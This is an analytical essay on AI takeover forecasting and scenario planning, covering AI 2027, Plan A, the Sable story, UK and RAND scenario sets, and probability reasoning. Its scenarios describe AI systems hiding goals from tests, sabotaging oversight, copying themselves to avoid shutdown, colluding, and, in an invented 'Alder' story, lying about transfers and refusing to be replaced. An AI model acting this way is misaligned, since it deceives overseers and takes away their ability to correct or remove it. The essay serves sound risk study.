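Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". The newspaper's columnist was more sympathetic and called it "rigorously researched science fiction". But he warned that writers who want a dramatic story may overlook duller outcomes, such as AI that generally behaves well and causes little trouble.

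Farhadi's remark has aged badly as a judgement about the pace of AI progress. Critics have a better case when they ask where the numbers came from. *AI 2027* has long technical supplements, but not all of the forecasts in them came before the story. Lifland told AXRP that, roughly speaking, the team forecast computing power and the AI's goals first and then wrote the story to fit. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but mainly they explained what the team already thought, so the project's most famous number began as an intuition.

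The model also had problems, some of which Peter Johnson pointed out before a longer critique followed. One of the model's methods extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The resulting forecast depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the task length becomes infinite after ten times the duration of the first doubling, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to 10. If the doubling time stays constant, the task length is always finite.

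In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that disagreement on this point can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder. They had already corrected the model in 2025, which helped push Lifland's median back by two years. They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared.

Lifland accepts some of the technical criticisms but rejects nearly all of the arguments that writing such scenarios has little value. The team's main defence is that readers can dispute specific steps in a concrete story and check later who was right. The team invited people to write competing scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes, though Lifland was disappointed by the response. The team also concedes, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, that a story hides how sure its writers are of each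 part, since they can hardly write "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in a narrative. Writers may also grow more confident in a story simply because they have written it down.

The critics are right that the model made the date look more rigorous than it was. But a forecast can also rest on human judgement, which forecasters routinely score. Todd found that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated recent AI progress. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a scenario, and it asks readers to judge it by its accuracy. It has done well so far, but the hardest part of that test is still to come.

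### Plan A is a recommendation with predictions inside it

The same team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Their announcement, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), says that the plan describes what "should" happen, not what "will" happen, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. Alexander's announcement, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), calls it "a wish list". Journalists seem to have understood the difference. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the new work as a prescription from a group that had earlier made a prediction.

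In this story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to delay it. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the countries enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after people have had time to prepare. Börjeson and colleagues would call this a normative scenario.

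But the authors also say that the plan's *effects*, as the story depicts them, are predictions. They do not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they do expect roughly these results if governments adopt it. Nobody can score a conditional forecast like this unless the condition comes true. If the two countries never make the deal, no one will find out whether the authors were right about the economy of 2035 under Plan A. Critics therefore have to look for weak points in advance, and the authors wrote a story partly to expose them, a practice they call scenario scrutiny.

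So the fair test is whether the two governments could make such a deal, keep it, and catch each other cheating. It also helps to ask whether another plan would work better. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) compares its plan with four alternatives and calls for people to develop rival plans in the same depth.

In November, four months after publishing Plan A, the team forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in the story. They had chosen 2029 because a concrete story needs concrete dates, and they had always wanted governments to act soon. They now call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. But the story also includes a crash programme to develop verification technology, without which a robust deal would be much harder. If the November forecast is right, governments have far less time for that programme than they do in Plan A.

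### Sable and "What failure looks like"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's will kill everyone. The book includes a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes to computers outside its makers' control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People turn to AI for cures and give it more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this route. They claim to know only the ending, much as an amateur playing chess against a top program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves.

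Showing that the virus would not work therefore does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and finding the story gripping is not evidence for it. The story mainly helps people who cannot imagine how something without a body could defeat people with armies. Whether an AI *would* defeat them depends on the rest of the book and on whether the chess comparison holds. Chess programs have beaten people in a great many recorded games, but there is no such record of AI against humanity. Kokotajlo's team took a risk that Yudkowsky and Soares avoided, because a stall in AI progress in 2025 would have made *AI 2027* look foolish without affecting the story of Sable.

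Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published "What failure looks like" in March 2019. He thought the usual image of a malicious AI suddenly overpowering its makers was probably wrong, and he wanted to offer a more realistic one. In one part of the essay, people train AI systems to pursue whatever they can measure, such as a fall in *reported* crime, and these targets gradually displace what people wanted. People slowly lose the ability to steer society, without anyone seizing power. In the other part, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as that serves their interests, until some shock makes many of them fail at once and people cannot regain control.

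Christiano's 2019 essay has no dates or named companies, so it can't be scored in the way that *AI 2027* can, but its claim that failure will be gradual and involve many systems could still prove false. A regulator who believes this claim will worry more about whole industries coming to depend on AI than about a single model escaping from a laboratory, as in the story of Sable. The essay is best judged by whether it helps people notice dangers that the more dramatic stories leave out. Christiano allowed that if AI progress were fast enough, events would look more like the image of AI catastrophe he was criticising. If *AI 2027* is right about the timing, that exception matters much more now than it did in 2019.

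## How is a set of scenarios built, and where does AI takeover fit in it?

Someone planning for AI takeover needs a wider range of futures than the two endings of *AI 2027* or the single one in the story of Sable. Planners can't write a story for every possible future, and how they choose which to write can determine whether takeover appears at all. The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, built by much the same method. In the newer set, AI systems with hidden goals end up controlling critical systems, but the summaries of the older set describe nothing similar.

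### From a decision to a few stories

Planners usually build a set in six steps.

1. *Fix the decision and the time horizon.* An electricity regulator, for instance, might have to decide in 2027 whether AI agents may run the national grid without a person approving each action, and want to look ahead to 2032.
2. *List the driving forces.* These are developments outside the regulator's control that could affect how the decision turns out, such as the price of computing power or the reliability of AI agents.
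3. *Rank them by importance and uncertainty.* Forces that rank high on both are the critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements, such as the squeeze on supply in Wack's oil scenarios, belong in every story.
4. *Choose the axes.* An axis runs between two extreme but plausible outcomes of one critical uncertainty.
5. *Discard combinations that contradict themselves.* If AI progress has stalled, for example, AI is probably not doing all of AI research.
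6. *Write the stories.* Each one has to explain how the world got from today to that combination of outcomes.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* followed most of these steps. The office developed the set quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it in April 2025. With help from more than 70 experts, it listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each made 32 combinations. The office tested every outcome against every other, which cut the list to 13, and experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. A scenario's place in the final set is therefore little evidence of how likely it is. The office also named four trends that it considered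 more certain, including that the leading models would keep improving, and assumed them in all five scenarios.

Choosing the factors is hard because many of them cause one another. If two factors used as axes tend to move together, some combinations of them will contain few or no plausible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a 2025 set of scenarios for policymakers, especially in Europe, started from 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how much AI can do by itself, and a global economic crisis because its main effect would be to reduce funding for AI development.

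### Takeover as one cell of four

The simplest method is to take two critical uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and draw a grid of four futures. Suppose the electricity regulator's two uncertainties are whether advanced AI systems have the goals their makers intended and whether safety tests can reveal an AI's actual goals. The regulator leaves its decision off the axes because it wants to test both answers in every future. Here is what might happen in each one if it says yes.

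| | Tests reveal an AI's real goals | Tests don't reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI has the intended goals** | *Earned trust.* The AI passes its tests and runs the grid well, as the regulator had good reason to expect. | *Lucky guess.* The AI runs the grid well, but the regulator had no way of knowing that it would. |
| **The AI has other goals** | *Recall.* The tests expose the AI, and the regulator withdraws its licence. | *Takeover.* The AI passes every test, gains control of more systems and then refuses to give them up. |

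Recall and Takeover begin with the same AI, so bad goals are not enough to produce a takeover. The writer also has to explain why nobody noticed those goals in time. Perhaps the AI could tell when it was being tested, or perhaps the engineers had doubts and their managers overruled them. Those two explanations call for different precautions. Someone writing only a takeover story could easily leave the explanation out.

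Lucky guess and Takeover look the same to the regulator until the AI in Takeover refuses to hand back control. In both, the AI has a perfect test record and electricity is cheap. Because the regulator won't know which future it is in, it has to pick one policy for both, such as keeping enough staff to run the grid by hand, and accept that the money will be wasted in Lucky guess.

The bottom right-hand cell doesn't have to end in takeover, either. An AI with hidden goals might be too weak to hold on to the grid, and engineers might get it back after a week of blackouts. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, set out four assumptions behind their own takeover scenario, "The AGI Coup":

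- AI systems come to pursue goals that are against human interests.
- Human oversight and safety engineering fail to stop them.
- The systems collude with one another, and do it well.
- Together they can overthrow existing powers, including governments.

The regulator's axes cover the first two assumptions, but the other two are hidden inside the cell, where a reader could miss them. RAND also has less evidence for the assumptions later in the list. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals and early work suggesting that language models might collude, but they deliberately don't try to explain how a coup would succeed. They say knowledge of human coups is of limited help.

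Another weakness of the grid is that it leaves out capability. A very capable AI with bad goals would presumably try to defeat the tests, so Recall becomes less likely as AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that the Recall cell is empty for a superintelligent AI. The regulator could add capability as a third factor, but the number of combinations would then start to grow quickly.

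### What to do with 15 million combinations

**Morphological analysis** is a method for handling many factors at once. The planner lists the possible values of each factor, then looks for pairs of values that can't occur together and deletes every combination that contains such a pair.

Planners need something like this because people can reason directly about every combination of only a few factors. A review by Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, estimates the limit at four to six. In one of the review's examples, Hua and Belfield asked how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI developed. They used four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6). That was too many to assess, so they mostly examined the factors one at a time.

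By doing so they gave up what Convergence Analysis calls combination effects. Someone might prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and might also prefer that it be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, the same person may prefer five years, because the benefits would come sooner. Looking at the two factors separately would not reveal this.

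In another of the review's examples, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. A person who spent one minute on each, without breaks, would need almost 29 years.

Checking pairs of values takes much less work than checking every combination. Forty-seven values can form at most 1,081 pairs, and each pair the planner rejects rules out every combination that contains it. The Centre for Future Generations turned its nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Rejecting one pair of answers removes 128 of them.

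Kilian and colleagues asked experts for their forecasts on each factor, then used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. This is awkward because one of the review's reasons for recommending scenario planning is that AI experts disagree widely and change their answers when a question is reworded. The four scenarios may still be a fair summary of what experts expected, but they are much less useful for finding a future the experts overlooked.

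Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 factors affect one another and the chance of a catastrophe, rather than listing combinations. A policy's effect is represented as a change to one of the factors. The review describes this approach as fragile because it takes a lot of work in advance and a simple diagram of causes is unlikely to be right.

### How a consistency check can delete takeover

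Checking pairs can lead planners to rule out takeover scenarios. Suppose the regulator adds two more yes-or-no factors to its grid: whether AI runs many critical systems, and whether it could resist being removed from them. The grid now has 16 combinations. A colleague then makes the sensible-sounding argument that "the AI has unintended goals" and "AI runs many critical systems" can't go together, because nobody would hand over power stations to an AI like that. Deleting that pair removes four combinations, including takeover.

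The colleague's reasoning works only if people know about the AI's goals. The contradiction arises only when unintended goals, tests that reveal them, and widespread use occur together. Deleting only the combinations with all three removes two of the 16 and leaves takeover among those that remain. The Centre for Future Generations checked triplets as well as pairs, which helps avoid ruling out a pair when the contradiction depends on a third factor.

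Something similar may have happened in the older British set. The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on its five uncertainties, and two scenarios had the top score for capability. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 1 for safety but only 2 for use, while "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5 for use but 4 for safety. None of the five scenarios had AI that was very capable, unsafe *and* widely used, which is roughly what most takeover stories depend on. The combination could have been dropped at the consistency check or in the experts' vote, or the office may have found others more interesting.

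The missing combination appeared three years later in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its "Take-Off" scenario scores 5 for capability, 1 for security (the new name for safety) and 4 for adoption. To make this believable, the report describes an AI that is good at hiding its goals and governments in an arms race that dismiss the warnings they do get.

### What four real sets include and leave out

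| Set | Scenarios | Do AI systems escape control? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 | Not in the summaries | New action by the UK government; largely favourable futures |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 5 | Yes, in Take-Off, and on a smaller scale in Open Frontier | Action by the UK government |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 5, with 10 endings | Yes, in an ending called Loss of Control | Very powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale |
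| RAND (Pavel and colleagues), 2025 | 8 | Yes, in The AGI Coup | Futures in which AGI is impossible or changes little |

**The British set of 2023.** The office wrote these scenarios "policy off", meaning the UK government introduces no new measures to shape AI. Civil servants could then add a policy to each story and see whether it helped. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so the office also left out largely favourable scenarios. It conceded that a government which did nothing until 2030 was implausible. All five stories are therefore grim by design, which isn't evidence that the future will be grim. Knife's Edge comes closest to loss of control, with a system that may have become too general for anyone to test in all its uses. The office also reported that many experts considered existential risk from AI very unlikely, which may help explain why it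 went no further towards loss of control.

The British office published its updated set of scenarios in June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. In one scenario, Take-Off, the leading AI system picked up a goal of resisting human control during its training, and its developers didn't notice. By 2030 it runs critical systems and secretly sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss each incident as a one-off. The story ends there, with the AI in a position to take over. A short outlook to 2040 adds that AI systems *could* resort to extreme measures to keep or gain power, but leaves open whether this one takes over.

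A less dramatic loss of control appears in "Open Frontier", where capability has the lowest score, though AI is still substantially better than today's. Rogue systems have gathered resources, avoided being shut down and caused service outages. The Centre for Future Generations would probably have deleted this future early on, because it discarded combinations in which AI could not greatly speed up AI research and nobody had found a dependable way to give AI the right goals. It considered misalignment less critical when AI was less capable. The British scenarios would be more useful to a planner who worries mainly about cyberattacks and outages, because one of the five includes moderately capable rogue AI.

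The 2026 set is also meant to leave out action by the UK government, but this is hard to do consistently. In "Augmented Growth", a more hopeful scenario that the office added for balance, the "Five Eyes" countries, which include Britain, help set shared safety standards for AI. Britain probably could not have taken part without adopting a policy.

The Centre for Future Generations organises its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In the Loss of Control ending, AI systems trying to consolidate their power push up the amount of computing used to train new models in 2031 and 2032. The stories also include governments, and one of the team's nine factors is a binding agreement to restrict dangerous AI, signed by at least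 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union.

The team also left out a future it thought plausible, in which very powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without being misused on a large scale. It explained that misuse mattered more for policy and that it had to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Smaller open models do well in one of the Plateau endings. But an official deciding whether to ban the most powerful ones would see them only in futures where they do great harm, and might think the case for a ban is stronger than it is.

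One of its consistency rules also excludes scenarios that combine a developer at least a year ahead of everyone with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. That makes sense if the front-runner is American. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the best American company is certainly less than a year ahead, so the rule seems to exclude that future as a side effect.

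The RAND table has two rows and four columns. The rows separate worlds in which one actor leads the development of AGI from worlds in which several race. In the columns, AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. These columns are outcomes, whereas the regulator's axes were conditions. Once the table had a column for worlds in which both sides lose power, the team needed stories for it, and AI takeover was an obvious candidate. An outcome axis is a good way to make sure an unwelcome future is considered, but it is less useful for showing what would cause that future.

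The AGI Coup sits in the row where one actor leads, yet in the story several companies race to build AGI and the resulting AI systems work together. The story would need almost no changes to fit the other row, so this takeover doesn't seem to depend on the number of developers. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes are not fully independent. They tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and warn that the scenarios may reflect any blind spots those experts had. They included no column for a world in which the United States and its adversaries gain equally, because they thought AGI would usually favour one side.

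### Does a tidy set make remote futures look likely?

None of these four sets includes estimates of how likely its scenarios are, and readers who see the scenarios in a neat table may assume they are equally likely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the newer British set, gave each scenario two or three short paragraphs, including the one where AI progress slowed down and the one where AI systems hid their goals and took over critical systems. An official who read only that report might well conclude that each scenario had about a one-in-five chance.

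Counting this way would give takeover one chance in eight in RAND's table, one in ten among the Centre for Future Generations' endings, and none in the older British set. These numbers reflect only how each team divided possible futures into scenarios. RAND could have cut takeover's share to one in fifteen by giving each of the other seven scenarios two endings.

The objection is therefore right about how people are likely to read a set of scenarios, but it isn't a good reason to leave takeover out. A reader who judges likelihood by counting scenarios would then give takeover no chance at all. Pavel and colleagues openly chose their scenarios for their impact, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The Centre for Future Generations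 decided against giving likelihoods because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there.

Those are good reasons to include takeover in a set, but they don't help anyone divide a budget. Suppose the electricity regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has unintended goals and a 50% chance that tests can't reveal an AI's goals. If the two are independent, Takeover has a probability of 5% and Lucky guess has 45%, although both cells take up the same space on the page. If an AI with unintended goals can always fool the tests, Takeover rises to 10% and Recall falls to zero. Planners disagree about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities for AI takeover, but a regulator that spends the same amount on every cell is in effect assuming some anyway.

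## How much detail should a takeover story have?

The Takeover cell in the electricity regulator's scenario grid held one sentence about an AI that passes every test, gains control of more systems and refuses to give them up. Anyone who turns that sentence into a story faces the specificity dilemma of how much detail to add. Critics have called some published takeover stories too vague and others too detailed, and have sometimes made both complaints about the same story.

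### Too vague and too detailed

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the first complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics think its work is dangerous, so they have a stake in the argument. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want a theory with testable consequences for the AI systems people use today. They argue that if a theory applies only to future superintelligence, nobody can show that it is false. Dubber and Lazar similarly wrote in 2025 that researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and a priori terms" (quoted in *On thinking about AI risks concretely*).

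A detailed takeover story can be as hard to test as a vague one if its writers commit to none of the details. The story of Sable has plenty of detail, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only the ending. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that each detail is another chance to be wrong.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, makes the opposite complaint, calling the story a "house of improbable longshots". To illustrate, he supposes that its darker ending needs eight things to happen, gives each what he considers a generous 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. Yet he also objects that the story never explains how anyone built its series of increasingly capable AI systems, although any explanation would have added more steps to his calculation.

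Yudkowsky himself once worried about too much detail. In *Burdensome Details*, he warned of futurists "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

### Eight steps and ten routes

Suppose a takeover story has eight steps and a reader thinks each has an 80% chance of happening. The chance that they all happen is

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%.

So a story made entirely of likely steps will probably not come true. Now suppose there are ten separate routes to takeover, each with only a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that they all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

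1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

These results are compatible. A route with thirteen steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of about 5.5%, so every individual takeover story could be very unlikely even if takeover itself is not. Showing that *AI 2027* won't happen as written therefore doesn't show that people will keep control of AI.

Both calculations depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. In the first, the 80% for each step has to be its probability *given* that all the earlier steps have happened, because

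P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If completing the first four steps made the last four easier, so that each had a 95% chance, the chance of all eight would rise from 17% to 33%. The calculation gives the chance of this particular story, which equals the chance of takeover only if takeover requires all eight steps.

The second calculation assumes that the routes are independent. Suppose instead that every route requires AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. If there is a 20% chance of such systems, and each route would then have a 25% chance of succeeding, each route still has a 5% chance overall (0.2 × 0.25). But the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 40% to about 19%, and it can't exceed 20% however many routes the writer adds.

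### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of a list of steps tend to get an answer that is far too low. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or just under 2% overall. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%, whereas Silver's figures implied 25%.

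Yudkowsky thinks one mistake is to forget that the probability of each later stage is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. Even people who know this underestimate how much they would change their minds about a candidate who had already surprised them four times. They may also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, which a sceptic will be tempted to do.

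One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method, since multiplying stages would also have given low odds to many candidates who lost. The figures for Trump's last two stages are better evidence, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article about the argument, says the error is probably in those figures rather than in the low starting estimate. But multiplying gives the correct result if the probabilities are correct. In the replies to Yudkowsky's post, one reader quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time". Another reader complains that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it.

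Marcus's calculation mistakenly treats the eight conditions as independent. He did this for simplicity, but a company whose AI already did most of its research would presumably find the next step easier. His answer also depends almost entirely on the 5% he gave each step. At 80% per step, the same story becomes 4.3 billion times more likely. In 2025 he thought there was little chance that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of the year, and every later step depended on that. Yet the story's authors graded its section on early 2026 as very close to events. Anyone who doubts the story would do better to argue about particular steps.

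*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people who worry about takeover can make the reverse mistake. A writer who lists thirty independent routes at 5% each gets a 79% chance of takeover. If the right figure for each route were 1%, the total would be 26%. Readers may not notice how much the list has inflated the total, because few would object to 5% for any one route.

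The same multiplication can also make the hopeful outcome look unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares think the paths to a good future are "narrow and fragile". If people can keep control only when eight things go right, each with an 80% chance, then the chance of safety is 17%. Wack used this argument against Shell's own plans when he listed the three miracles they needed. The disagreement is over whether takeover or safety requires more things to happen, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that.

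### What detail does to readers

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people judged more detailed descriptions to be more probable. In the most famous one, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second. The students may have taken plain "bank teller" to mean one who was *not* a feminist. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher.

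Their experiments on forecasts are closer to takeover stories. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A second group, asked about both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, gave 0.47%, more than three times as much.

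Adding a motive had a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Writing that an AI copied itself "to avoid being shut down" may also make the copying more believable.

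The experiments show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. The mention of Poland may have led the second group of forecasters to guess too high, or the first group may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion. A takeover story could likewise lead readers to overestimate a danger or make them aware of one they had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability.

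Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference in either experiment. Carroll's results suggest that picturing an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, whereas earlier researchers had thought that such effects came from working out its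 causes.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) found that whether imagining an illness made it seem more or less likely depended on how easily people could picture it. A story about infected computers might therefore raise a reader's estimate of takeover, while one about an alien form of reasoning might lower it, even if the second were more accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the more familiar kind. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would be hard to believe in a story, and they describe their own story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

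Writers are exposed to these effects too, and for longer than their readers. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project worries about becoming more confident in a story by writing it down.

People can judge combinations of events more accurately when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake, and that fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many were over 55. The reader of a takeover story could imagine 100 futures, ask in how many of them the AI has hidden goals, and then ask in how many of *those* it escapes detection.

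### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison is also a reply to people who want more detail. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on their book's website, they point out that to predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, they would have to play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* similarly argues that the more confident people are in a chess program's strength, the surer they are that it will win, even though they can't say how. If this holds for AI takeover, the prediction doesn't depend on particular moves, so nobody needs to multiply their probabilities.

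But people know that Stockfish will win because it is already much better than they are at chess. The analogy assumes that AI would have a comparable advantage over humanity, which critics of the takeover argument doubt. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. They doubt that this would make it much better at long-term strategy, because the real world is so chaotic that even a very clever planner can predict little beyond some point. People would also have AI tools of their own, which a chess player is not allowed to use.

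As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored 1.2 above it and earned a third as much. This shows that companies don't choose their leaders by test scores alone. But everyone in the comparison was human, so the scores are poor evidence about an AI far outside the human range. Their point about AI tools is stronger, though it fails if the tools share the hidden goals of the system they are meant to help defeat.

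Even in chess, a better player can lose from a bad enough position. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated roughly 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. A master is rated about 2200, and Stockfish about 3550. Without its queen, the program lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without a rook, it won nearly every game, and titotal played about 50 games before winning one. A rogue AI that people discovered early might similarly be far cleverer than its opponents but have far fewer resources.

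A chess program designed for such handicaps has since done much better. At a tournament in November 2025, a version of Leela Chess Zero played 31 games without one of its rooks against strong players, including two International Masters, the rank below grandmaster. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). It played quickly, often in several games at once, while its opponents had at least 90 minutes each. It kept positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in fast games when the program starts without its queen, so titotal's extra queen would probably not be enough at that speed.

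People can easily underestimate how large a disadvantage a stronger player can overcome, particularly one that has practised playing from behind. But five players beat the program in Jerusalem, and nobody could have predicted the results without knowing which pieces were missing. The writer of a takeover story can use the chess argument to justify leaving out the moves, but still needs to describe the starting position: what the AI controls, what people control, and why the AI is better at this particular contest.

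### Which details does the ending depend on?

Planners add detail mainly to find out what they have been assuming. For example, when the AI Futures Project tried to write out the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*, it realised that much of the verification technology did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it. A scenario that said only that the two countries agree to a pause would have hidden this problem.

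The team also admits that readers can't tell from a story which details are "load-bearing", so debates can get stuck on minor ones. It recommends footnotes and supplements. The writer could address the problem more directly by changing each detail in turn and checking whether the ending still follows. If it doesn't, the detail is essential and needs evidence.

Here is a short invented story to try this on:

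> In March 2029 the finance ministry of a mid-sized country lets an AI system called Alder draft its budget. Alder does it well, and by the autumn it also runs the government's payments. An auditor finds that Alder has twice given a false reason for moving money between programmes. Her report goes to a committee that relies on Alder to summarise its papers, and nothing happens. Two years later a new government tries to replace Alder, but nobody on the staff can make the payments without it. The ministers give up after pensions go unpaid for nine days, and later governments do not try again.

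| Detail | What happens if it changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The year, the country and the pensions | The government still can't replace Alder | Interchangeable |
| Alder hides why it moves money | The government depends on software it dislikes, but no AI is pursuing control | Essential |
| The auditor's warning has no effect | The ministry replaces Alder while it still can | Essential |
| The committee relies on Alder's summaries | An overworked committee might miss the warning anyway | Interchangeable for the ending |
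| Nobody can make payments without Alder | The new government switches it off | Essential |
| Later governments don't regain that ability | Alder's control is temporary | Essential |

Some details can be replaced without changing whether a takeover could happen, but still matter to someone deciding how to prevent it. For example, the story would end the same way without the committee's summaries, but a different precaution would be needed. If Alder kept the warning from the committee, auditors need a way to report that doesn't pass through the AI, but a separate channel wouldn't help if the committee was too busy to read the warning.

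The period doesn't have to be exactly nine days, but it has to be longer than the government can bear and shorter than the time staff would need to restore payments by hand. If they could do that in a week, the story would fail. A real finance ministry could find out now how long its staff would need to make payments without their software.

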